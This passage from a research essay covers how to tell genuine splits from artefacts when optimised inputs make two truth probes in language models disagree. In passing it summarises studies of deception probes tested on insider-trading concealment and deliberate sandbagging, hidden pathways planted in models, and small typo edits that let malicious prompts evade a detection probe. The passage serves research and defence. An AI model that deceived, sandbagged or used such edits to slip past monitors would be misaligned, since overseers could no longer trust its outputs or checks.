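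Searching along a probe's direction can therefore find inputs that have the property the probe was trained to detect. The result is convincing because the model's wrong answers provide a check that doesn't depend on the probe. A search for inputs on which two truth probes disagree has no such check. It also gets little guidance from the signal the probes share, because anything they both track raises both scores and largely cancels out of w_A − w_B.

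### Later searches

*ADAPT* (Cardoso et al., 2026) first builds prompts from the model's own likely continuations, then alternates between gradient-based swaps and swaps that the model predicts. It keeps three groups of prompts apart so that they don't all converge on the same answer. Across 486 features, it reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6% and than GCG on 70.4%. The comparison ignored fluency, which is a large part of what EPO optimizes.

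Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether the fluency term helps. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the known pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference. Among prompts found without the penalty, those with higher activations were usually easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.645). So gibberish can be informative about a sparse autoencoder feature, which is designed to respond to a single pattern. There is less reason to expect gibberish to be informative about the difference between two probes, because training did not give that direction a single meaning.

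Their results also show that a failed search is weak evidence. When they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt on difficult features, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest natural activation. So even if one search finds no input on which two probes disagree, another search might find one.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) tested directions closer to truth probes in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. They took the difference in mean activations between examples with and without an unwanted trait, then used EPO to find eight-token prompts that moved the activation away from the trait. One trait was hallucination, measured with questions about common misconceptions. The best prompt for that direction lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 51% to 45%. A prompt found for a random direction raised it to 68%,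 so optimised text can change a model's answers considerably even when the direction has no particular meaning.

The most effective prompts were often incoherent, and some worked through a shortcut. In the test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), the sycophantic answer often had the label "(A)". Some prompts contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to copy that label. The projection score and the behaviour both improved, but possibly for a reason unrelated to sycophancy.

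### The objective for a splitting input

To search for an input that splits two truth probes, let their scores be s_A(x) = w_A·h(x) + b_A and s_B(x) = w_B·h(x) + b_B, where h(x) is the activation that the text x produces. The objective is

s_A(x) − s_B(x) − λC(x).

The constants b_A and b_B don't affect which text is best, so this is EPO with w_A − w_B as the target direction. Swapping the probes searches for text with a higher score on B than on A.

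A large gap does not guarantee opposite answers. If the scores are 9 and 3, the gap is 6, but both probes classify the statement as true. With scores of 1 and −1, the gap is only 2, but the probes disagree. Replacing the difference with

min{s_A(x), −s_B(x)}

solves this, because the minimum is positive only when probe A answers "true" and probe B answers "false". The probes also need comparable scales. Multiplying w_A and b_A by ten changes none of probe A's answers, but it would make the original objective depend almost entirely on probe A. Dividing each probe's scores by their standard deviation on the training data is a simple remedy.

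### What the fluency penalty controls

With a penalty weight of λ = 2, the search accepts a rise of 1 in average cross-entropy only if the gap between the scores grows by more than 2. A higher λ therefore removes splits that depend on very improbable text.

Because C(x) is an average, one strange token raises it only slightly in a long prompt. Suppose a replacement token is about 400 times less likely than the original, so that its log-probability is lower by 6, and the other tokens' probabilities don't change. C(x) then rises by 0.5 in a 12-token prompt but only 0.1 in a 60-token prompt.

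A low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee natural text either. To compare language models, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for sentences on which two models disagreed. They replaced words to lower one model's probability for a sentence without lowering the other's. People still tended to prefer the original sentences.

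In one pair of sentences found by search, GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a far higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten participants chose the second as more likely to occur. The models tested were small by current standards, but the same problem could affect any model that supplies the fluency score, because the search will favour text whose probability the model overestimates.

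The penalty also does not constrain the activation. Natural-sounding text can combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way, as the prompt with "ie example" did, which can produce an unusual activation. In the three-coordinate example with truth, belief and an irrelevant property j, the penalty would prevent an artefact only if a large j required improbable text.

Prompts found by a search without a penalty can be easy to recognise from their activations. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for strange prompts that made a model produce nearly the same continuations as a natural prompt. Linear classifiers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy, even using only a few entries of the activation. Setting those entries to zero usually affected the model's predictions about equally for both kinds. The entries that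 distinguish searched prompts therefore need not be the ones that drive the model's output.

In the models Saini and colleagues studied, about 50 sparse autoencoder features were normally active per token. Prompts optimised for a difference-of-means direction raised that number, and adding the direction to the activation raised it much further, to over 150.

The search can also change whether a sentence is true. Replacing "Canada" with "Chile" in "The city of Toronto is in Canada" leaves a fluent sentence but makes it false, so the original label no longer applies and someone has to judge the new sentence. An output like the shingles sentence may not contain a clear statement to judge.

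A search can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the statement fixed and varying only the text around it. But that text can turn a factual claim into a line of fiction or a deliberate lie, and it can also change how the model represents truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, adding an instruction changed the direction a newly trained probe learned. Two probes trained on bare statements might therefore disagree only because of the added text.

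### Artefacts close to natural activations

Artefacts can also arise without strange text or distant activations. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to a text could greatly alter which sparse autoencoder features were active, while the model's activations seemed to change little. Someone reading the features would have concluded that the text was now about something else.

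The evidence that the activations were stable is indirect. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business. After the changes, the share of cases that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in some settings it did not rise at all. This shows that the properties remained readable, but it does not measure how far the activations moved. The activations must have moved somewhat for the features to change, because the features are computed from them. The features were also sensitive to harmless edits. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of active features by about 30%.

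For truth probes, the algebra makes the same kind of failure possible. If a change in the text moves the activation by Δh, the gap between the probes' scores changes by

(w_A − w_B)·Δh,

which can be as large as |w_A − w_B||Δh|. If w_A − w_B has length 20, a movement of only 0.1 can change the gap by 2, enough to turn scores of 1 and 1 into 2 and 0. A slightly larger movement would make the probes disagree. An artefact split therefore need not lie far from natural activations, and a test that measures only distance could miss it.

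Truth probes may still be more robust than sparse autoencoder features. A feature switches on or off at a threshold, so a small shift in the activation can change which features are active, whereas a linear probe's score changes smoothly and its answer changes only near the decision boundary. The linear probes in this study were robust to the edited text, but the edits were designed to change the features, not the probes' scores. A search aimed at the probes might have found larger errors.

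### Direct evidence on truth probes

No published experiment seems to have optimised inputs to make two truth probes disagree. The claims here about truth probes are therefore inferred from searches on neurons, sparse autoencoder features, random directions and other probes.

Researchers have separated the candidates by designing the inputs themselves, as Ying and colleagues did with expectation-inverted lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) addresses another ambiguity. A probe trained only on contexts where the model answers truthfully could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model will give. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive contexts when labelled examples are available. In its experiments, probes trained only on truthful contexts followed the correct answer in middle layers and reversed in later ones.

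In these experiments, the researchers knew which property they had changed before they read the probes. An optimiser can find a text on which the probes disagree, but it doesn't identify which property causes the disagreement. Based on existing searches, such texts can probably be found for many pairs of probes, but it isn't known how many of the disagreements would be genuine.

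## Tests that separate an artefact from a real disagreement

When a search finds an input on which two truth probes disagree, a researcher can investigate why by comparing its activations with those of natural inputs, rewriting the text, refitting the probes or intervening in the model. No single test is conclusive, because each can give the same result for an artefact as for a real disagreement.

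### Distance from natural activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation h is compared with a reference set. If the reference activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

The same number comes from dividing the activation's deviation along each principal component by the reference set's standard deviation along that component, then summing the squares. A small deviation therefore adds a lot to the total if it is along a component that hardly varies in the reference set.

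An artefact should lie far from natural activations if it comes from a component that barely varies in ordinary text. But a real disagreement between the probes also looks extreme if the reference set is their own training data. In the invented figures below, a common misconception moves the activation 2 units along the difference between the truth and belief directions, and an artefact moves it 2 units along a component for odd punctuation.

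| Reference set | Standard deviation, truth minus belief | Distance of misconception | Standard deviation, punctuation | Distance of artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training statements about cities | 0.01 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Ordinary statements on many subjects | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 10 |

Against the narrow reference set, the misconception looks ten times as unusual as the artefact, but against the broad set, the artefact looks more unusual. A splitting input that is far from the training data but not unusual among ordinary statements is therefore a good candidate for a genuine split, while one that is far from both sets is more likely to be an artefact.

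Another problem with the narrow distance is that it depends mostly on a constant the researcher chooses. A covariance matrix from 1,116 city statements with 4,096 entries each has no inverse, so researchers add a small constant to every variance. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) uses 0.001, which gives a distance of about 63 for a movement of 2 units along a direction that never varied. A constant of 0.1 would give about 6.

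Distance can also rank unusual inputs as more normal than ordinary ones. Saghir used nine features to summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer, and fitted a distance measure to ordinary messages. Its AUROC for distinguishing hateful messages from ordinary ones of similar length was 0.444, so the hateful messages tended to score as slightly more normal. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644.

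This happens because a group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus a term for its spread. With nine features, ordinary inputs have an average squared distance of about 9, all of it from spread. A group whose centre is 2 units away, but whose variance is only 40% as large, has an average of 4 + 9 × 0.4 = 7.6. Searched inputs could form a tight group like this if many search runs exploit the same trick. Five of ten further comparisons showed the expected order rather than the reversal, and the other five were inconclusive.

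Text length also affects anomaly scores. When Saghir compared spam with ordinary messages of similar length, the AUROC of another anomaly score fell from 0.919 to 0.530. The reference set for a 12-token prompt found by search should therefore consist of short texts. It should also use the token position that the probe reads, because averaging over a whole text can hide an unusual sequence, as *AP-OOD* (2026) shows with a toy example. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) examines how an input's classification can change with the reference sample, so a researcher should redraw the set several times.

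In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection: an input from a different distribution can have features similar to those of familiar inputs. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it gave dogs and cats similar features. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In larger networks, irrelevant feature components caused errors. Choosing the best components for each set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

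Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran the closest trial in language models, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained names from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained names from another. They fitted anomaly detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, and tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. But for Llama, the detectors' average was close to 0.5 on questions about city populations and on sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both.

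Detection was usually easier when each group had only one name, probably because the detectors picked up the name itself. Distance could also flag a real disagreement only because the search produced strange wording. Using several distance measures would add little protection, because their performance is closely correlated. Across tasks and layers, the correlation with Mahalanobis distance was 0.97 for a nearest-neighbour method and 0.99 for a count of sparse autoencoder features absent from the trusted data.

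### Rewording the claim

If the text found by the search makes an identifiable claim, a researcher can restate the claim in several plain ways and count how many versions still make the probes disagree. A disagreement about the claim should survive the rewording, but an artefact that depends on odd tokens should not. The researcher can also insert the odd tokens into true, widely believed statements. If the probes disagree on those too, the claim probably did not cause the original disagreement.

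Probes also react to changes that leave the meaning alone. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that one typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by an average of 43° to 56° in three language models, with almost no change in its length. For an activation of length R, a rotation by θ is a movement of

2R sin(θ/2),

which is 0.73R at 43° and 0.94R at 56°. About ten tokens later, the rotation had fallen below 15% of its original size.

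David and colleagues' probe detected malicious prompts by reading the activation at one position at the end of the user's message. About three small edits per message, mostly near the end, reduced the share of malicious prompts it caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They reduced this drop from 12 percentage points to 0.6 by adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there. The same fix could work for truth probes, but they would probably need refitting at the new position, because added text can change the direction that represents truth.

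To allow for these harmless effects, a researcher can apply the same kinds of rewording to splits with known causes. If, for example, rewording preserves 70% of genuine splits and 10% of artefacts, a genuine split is seven times as likely as an artefact to survive, while an artefact is only three times as likely as a genuine split to disappear. The researcher can't multiply these ratios across several rewordings of one claim, because the results are not independent.

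An artefact can survive every rewording if it depends on the text's subject. For example, if one probe has a leftover weight on medical vocabulary, every version of a medical claim will trigger that probe. Rewording is impossible when the searched text makes no clear claim. A real disagreement may also become easier to see in plain wording, since Haller and colleagues found that truth is harder to read from misspelt or rearranged statements.

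Johnston and colleagues tried a related method, repeating each question after the words "One answer is no" and measuring how far the model's answer shifted. The size of the shift was barely better than chance for recognising the faulty rule in Mistral, with an average AUROC of 0.506. This is only indirect evidence about rewording, because the new prompt suggested an answer and the experiment measured the model's output instead of a probe's score.

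### Natural counterparts

A real difference between truth and belief should also appear in text that nobody optimised. A researcher can run both probes on a large collection of ordinary statements, sort them by min{s_A, −s_B}, and read those that probe A classifies as true and probe B as false. If the input found by search reflects a real disagreement, some of these statements should share a describable property with it, such as being true but widely disbelieved.

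A shared theme among the statements the probes disagree on is not enough to show a real disagreement, because even random directions in BERT had top sentences with clear themes. A description of the theme should also predict where the probes will disagree on new statements. To test this, someone who has not seen the probe scores can write pairs of statements that differ in the proposed property but match in length, subject and style. If the probes disagree on the statements with the property and agree on the others, the description has passed a test that a coincidental theme would probably fail.

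Two linear probes from von Klinski and colleagues show a describable split. The first was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, presented as the model's own replies. The training data for the second, newer probe added statements about chemical symbols and questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, both probes tended to rank true answers higher when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, with AUROCs of 0.885 and 0.976. On the compliance test, where the true answer breaks a formatting rule, the first probe's AUROC was 0.105 and the second's was 1.000.

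The two probes therefore differ in how they respond to compliance with instructions, which anyone can check by writing more examples. Such a description may still be incomplete. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. Its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so it must also respond to something that the three tests did not vary.

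Finding no natural counterpart is weak evidence of an artefact. If a random sample of N statements contains no counterparts, the 95% upper limit on their frequency is about 3/N. Finding none in 100,000 statements therefore doesn't rule out a genuine kind of split that occurs three times in 100,000.

### Refitting the probes

If a disagreement is an artefact of accidental weights, it should depend on the particular pair of probes that the search used. A researcher can check this by resampling the original training statements with replacement, refitting both probes on each new set, and counting how many of the new pairs still disagree about the input that the search found. The input stays fixed, so the new probes have not influenced the search.

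*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used a similar procedure for probes of moral concepts. Each probe had 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples, in 32 pairs. The researchers refitted each probe on 200 resamples and called its direction stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

That standard would be too loose for splitting inputs. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a refitted direction of length 1 still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the original, and a search may exploit that component. Resamples also overlap heavily, since each contains about 64% of the original pairs on average. Counting opposite answers on the searched input measures disagreement more directly than comparing angles.

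Each refit should also use new random starting weights, because refitting from the same start could reproduce the same chance result. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that performance varied more between random starts as the test data became less like the training data. For Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, the standard deviation of the performance score across five starts was 0.10 on a different kind of task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the best, and still identified the choice of start as the main source of uncertainty.

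Averaging refitted probes can reduce accidental weights before the search begins. If these weights are independent between refits and average to zero, averaging 100 probes makes them about ten times smaller. Artefacts will persist if they come from unwanted weights that recur across refits. For example, if true statements in the training data happen to contain slightly more commas, most refits will give commas some weight.

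A real disagreement can also disappear when the probes are refitted. Suppose both probes were trained on statements for which truth always matches belief, and one came to track truth and the other belief only because they started from different weights. Refitting from new starting weights would produce probes that track different mixtures of truth and belief, so many of the new pairs would agree about a misconception. This would show that the training data did not determine the weights, but not that the original disagreement was meaningless. Refitting is more informative when the two probes were trained on different data or labels, because that difference remains in every refit.

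### Restricting the probes to selected components

Another way to remove accidental weights is to keep only the parts of an activation that vary in natural text. If the columns of U are the chosen principal components, the restricted activation is

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

The researcher then applies the probes to h′ instead of h, or fits new probes to the retained components. This removes a split caused by a component outside U and preserves a genuine split if U includes the relevant difference. Before discarding any components, the researcher can also calculate each one's contribution to the score gap, which is its share of (w_A − w_B)·(h − μ).

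The difficult part is choosing the components. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied this problem with deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on answers from simple role-play scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to lie, and tested them on three other datasets:

- **Insider Trading Report.** The model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information.
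- **Insider Trading Confirm.** After hiding its use of inside information, the model has to say whether it used any.
- **Sandbagging.** The prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 231 role-play responses for training. They averaged the layer 15 activations over each response, standardised every entry using the role-play data, and kept the 100 principal components with the most variance. All the probes used logistic regression.

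The researchers ran a greedy search over components to find out how well a probe trained on role-play could do on the target dataset. The search started with no components, repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on that dataset, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The weights always came from role-play data, but the search used target labels to choose the components. The researchers checked each choice on target examples that the search had not used.

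The table gives AUROCs for the two datasets where the ordinary probe left most room for improvement.

| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

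The greedy search needed only about 15 components for Insider Trading Report and 14 for Sandbagging, so training on the full activation had missed a combination of components that transferred well. The ordinary probe already reached 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, so the selection methods could not be told apart on that dataset.

Simple rules did not find the useful components. The same number of highest-variance components did much worse on the two harder datasets. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same results as the full activation. Choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data worked well for Insider Trading Report but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on Sandbagging.

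Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no target data. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It rated no component above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that it rated 6 in two separate runs. One of these components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details.

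A probe on these 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy one on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. It beat a probe on the other 81 components on all three datasets, and beat a probe on the 19 highest-variance components by a wide margin on the two harder ones. A comparison with many random sets of 19 components would help show how much of the gain came from the language model's judgement.

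Like the method that misled people about neuron 221, this one interprets a direction from its extreme examples. The improvement on new datasets gives some independent support for the language model's choices, but the language model also rejected useful components. It gave a score of 3 to a component that contrasted medical leave with project work, although the greedy search chose that component for both harder datasets. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on any component to check that it carries the contrast in its description, and they used one model and one training dataset.

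For truth probes, the greatest risk is that the restriction discards the component on which the rival probes differ. In the earlier example with truth, belief and punctuation, the training data have only one main component, the sum of truth and belief. Restricting both probes to that component would make them identical and remove the real disagreement along with the artefact. Components from a broad set of statements, including misconceptions, would preserve the disagreement, but they could also preserve punctuation if it varies enough in that set. A researcher who uses a language model to judge components should therefore specify which difference they want to study, as well as asking which components seem likely to transfer.

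### Comparing the processing path

The path test for feature visualisations compared synthetic images with photographs of the same class at each layer. For a splitting input that seems to involve a misconception, the equivalent test would compare its activations with those of natural misconceptions and unrelated statements. If the split is genuine, the input's activations should resemble those of natural misconceptions well before the layer that the probes read, whereas an artefact may show this resemblance only near that layer or not at all. Later layers are irrelevant to the split because they cannot affect the probes' scores.

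This test requires natural counterparts. Unusual wording will reduce the similarity in early layers even when the split is real. The test also counts components that have no effect on either probe. Weighting each component by its effect on w_A − w_B would help, but a researcher would have to test the weighting on splits with known causes.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, developed a more selective test for patching experiments. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but some patches activated them. They could identify which successful patches depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off.

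Distance from natural activations at the patched position did not reveal which patches worked through a hidden pathway. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", two local distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so these patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did. One likely reason is that a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to trigger the hidden pathway, while the model's usual mechanism often required a larger one.

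Liu and Chen instead reran the model while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they had shown on natural prompts with the same answer. Let L be the log-odds in favour of one answer after the patch, L′ the log-odds with the neurons held in range, and m the typical size of the log-odds on natural prompts. The hidden-pathway contribution is

max{0, sign(L)(L − L′)}/m.

If L is 4, L′ is 1 and m is 3, the contribution is 1, which means activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much support as a typical natural answer has in total. When the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, this measure identified the misleading patches with average AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00.

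It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual. The AUROC then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the activations closer to similar natural ones before applying the limits raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but Qwen2.5-7B remained at 0.48 on the pronoun task.

A version of this test for truth probes would keep neurons within the ranges seen on natural prompts, but before the probes' layer instead of after a patch. Suppose this changes two probes' scores on an input found by search from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and 0.6. Both probes now classify the input as true, which suggests that their disagreement depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. An unchanged gap would be less informative, because an artefact can come from an unusual combination of ordinary values. A real disagreement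 could also disappear if the natural prompts contained too few misconceptions to show the full range of the relevant neurons.

Johnston and colleagues tested another measure of processing, the estimated effect of each attention head on the model's answer. Detectors based on this measure were worse overall than activation-based detectors, but sometimes worked modestly where those were at chance. The two kinds of detector had a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, so this measure gives more independent information than another distance would. A simple combination of the two did not improve detection.

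### Whole-state patching

Activation patching can also test a claim that the model uses one probe's direction, w_A, to produce its answers. The researcher chooses two natural statements that are equally widely believed but differ in truth, then copies either the whole activation or only its projection on w_A from one run to the other. If the claim is right, copying the whole activation should move the answer as expected, and copying the projection should produce a similar but possibly smaller change. If only the projection has an effect, the patch may be working through a pathway that is normally inactive.

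Liu and Chen's results support this caution about patches along learned directions. In models with hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches on the pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified models, no successful whole-activation patch showed a contribution above 1 from out-of-range activity. But this measure missed at least 97% of misleading patches when the hidden pathway kept every neuron in range, so the unmodified models may still have pathways of that kind.

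Copying a whole activation changes every property that differs between the two statements, so a large effect does not show that truth caused it. The effect can also be small because the same information reaches the output through another position. Liu and Chen note that activity outside the natural ranges may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output.

Patching is also poor evidence about what a probe tracks, because a model may represent truth along a direction that it does not use for its answer. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, adding domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but adding the most general truth direction slightly reduced performance. A researcher who kept only directions with the expected effect would have rejected the general direction, even though it separates true statements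 from false ones across many domains.

### An order of use

Before relying on these tests, a researcher should try them on disagreements with known causes. Labelled misconceptions on which a truth probe and a belief probe disagree can serve as examples of real disagreement. To produce artefacts, the researcher can fit two probes to resamples of the same varied data and search for inputs on which they disagree. The data should include enough labelled misconceptions that both probes have to track truth. Most of the disagreements should then be artefacts, since the two probes have the same target.

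The table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most costly. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on a searched split.

| Test | What it requires | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | One run of the model and two stored reference sets | Models trained to follow a faulty rule; use on truth-probe splits is by analogy |
| Refitting | The stored training activations | Truth probes with different random starts; resampling on probes of moral concepts |
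| Restricting components | Natural activations and a way to choose components | Deception probes |
| Rewording | Several versions of the claim and a check that they mean the same | Truth probes on altered versions of ordinary statements |
| Natural counterparts | A large scan, a description and new statements to test it | Truth and lie probes on text designed to separate two properties |
| Processing path | Natural counterparts and activations from many layers | Image networks and patched language models; use on truth probes is by analogy |
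| Whole-state patching | Matched statements and repeated interventions | Locating truth-related information in language models; use on splits is by analogy |

Quick tests help decide which splits to examine further, but discarding every split with a large distance or an unstable reading may remove genuine ones. Natural counterparts deserve the most effort because they test whether the proposed difference predicts the probes' answers on new statements whose truth people can judge.

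## What a trusted label shows when the split is an artefact

A label can help us choose between two truth probes only if the probes disagree about the labelled statement. But if the disagreement is an artefact, an accurate label can agree with either probe for reasons unrelated to what the probes track.

### Controversial stimuli

Researchers who compare neural networks as models of human vision also need disagreements, because accurate networks mostly agree about ordinary images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, tested networks on images synthesised to make them disagree. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximised

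min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to the presence of a 7. This score is high only if each network detects its own digit and not the other's. It plays the same role as min{s_A, −s_B} in a search for splitting inputs.

Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. A generative network, which learns what images of each digit look like instead of only learning to tell the digits apart, predicted their ratings best. But it did worse than the purely discriminative networks on the ordinary digits alone.

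Golan and colleagues argue that when two networks give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, however we define correctness. The search for inputs on which they disagree therefore needs no labels, and a single human judgement at the end provides evidence against at least one network.

The argument also applies to truth probes. When two networks disagree about a digit, both can be wrong. When both were discriminative, the images often looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. A truth probe, however, has only two possible answers, so if a statement is either true or false, exactly one of two disagreeing probes is right. Checking them against the label will therefore always favour one probe, even if the disagreement is an accident.

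Comparing models of human vision also has a different purpose from comparing truth probes. A good model of human vision should respond to strange images as people do, so an error on a strange image is a fault whatever its cause. We compare rival truth probes to learn which property each one tracks, and an error caused by odd punctuation does not help identify that property.

Golan and colleagues argued that synthesis will move towards the training distribution if two networks differ mainly on images like their training data, but that it can produce strange images if the networks also differ considerably outside that distribution. Rival truth probes agree on their training data, so the search has to move away from that data to find disagreement. It could still find natural statements, such as common misconceptions, but only if artefacts do not produce a larger gap between the probes and are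 not easier to reach.

### Disagreements in existing data

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) chooses inputs on which classifiers disagree from existing unlabelled data instead of synthesising them. In its example, every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so one classifier could rely on the animal and another on the background. A label for one picture of a cow in a desert is enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

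Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several output heads. Each head has to classify the labelled data correctly, while an extra loss term pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data towards statistical independence. Lee and colleagues chose independence over simply rewarding opposite answers because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same features. After training, people label the examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

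DivDis used 16 labels by default, though one was enough in a task that paired handwritten digits with photographs. In another task, where the background perfectly predicted the type of bird in the training pictures, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Using labels in the same way to choose between two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, so a few labels help only if one of the candidates has learned the right feature.

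Existing data limits how strange the labelled inputs can be, but the heads can still differ for irrelevant reasons. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, developed a related method that trains heads to disagree confidently only on the examples where they already disagree most. In their tests, DivDis worked best when the two candidate concepts disagreed on half of the unlabelled examples, while their method needed only a lower limit on how often the concepts disagree. They acknowledge that the heads may still learn to disagree about unrelated features. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* (2024) found that training more heads did not fix the weaknesses of such methods, and that the best training algorithm depended on the unlabelled data.

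Labelling only the largest disagreements also tends to select outliers. For truth probes, a researcher could instead collect natural statements on which the probes give opposite answers and label a random sample of them. The researcher could then use the majority of the labels to estimate which probe is right more often when they disagree about that kind of text, which is useful even if some of the disagreements are artefacts. Inputs found by search do not represent any comparable population. Golan and colleagues used both approaches to compare language models, taking some of the controversial sentence pairs directly from a corpus.

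### How the search can decide the winner

The calculations from here on are illustrations rather than published results. They use the earlier three-coordinate example, in which probe A tracks truth, probe B tracks belief, and the probes have weights of 0.6 and −0.6 on an irrelevant property j. Suppose a search changes j, for example by adding odd punctuation to a statement, but doesn't change the statement's truth or people's belief in it.

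| Starting statement | j after the search | Probe A | Probe B | Probe that matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | −2 | −0.2 (false) | 2.2 (true) | B |
| True and believed | 2 | 2.2 (true) | −0.2 (false) | A |
| False and not believed | −2 | −2.2 (false) | 0.2 (true) | A |
| False and not believed | 2 | 0.2 (true) | −2.2 (false) | B |

Every label is correct, but when the two probes disagree, the belief probe matches the label half the time. A researcher who started only from true statements and searched for inputs that A classifies as false and B as true would find that B matched the label every time, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that B tracks truth.

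In this situation, we know the winner before the search begins, because if the statement is true and stays true, any input that A classifies as true and B as false must favour A. The label only confirms that the statement's truth has not changed. The search shows whether it can find such an input.

The result is even more lopsided if only one probe has a weight on j. If B's weight were zero, changing j could alter only A's answers, so every artefact would be an error by A. The label would then always match B's answer, even though B tracks belief. If A's weight were zero, the label would always match A's answer, and the researcher would reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In both cases, the labels measure which probe is more sensitive to an irrelevant property.

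Two studies of face perception suggest that the kind of input searched can also affect which model performs best. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared six networks as models of how people judge the similarity of faces. They searched among faces generated by a 3D computer model. The best network was one trained to recover the 3D model's settings from a picture, and the researchers acknowledged that this gave it an advantage.

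*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 864 participants and added photorealistic faces from a different generator. On those faces, the best network overall was one trained to identify people in photographs. Within each type of face, however, the search mostly enlarged differences already present among randomly chosen faces. Synthesised disagreements can therefore give a sound ranking for one kind of input that may not hold for another.

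### Majority decisions with five labels

More labels can help if different artefacts favour different probes. Suppose that every genuine split favours the right probe, while each artefact is equally likely to favour either one. If an input is an artefact with probability q, its label favours the right probe with probability p = 1 − q/2. The chance that a majority of five labels favours the right probe is

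p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

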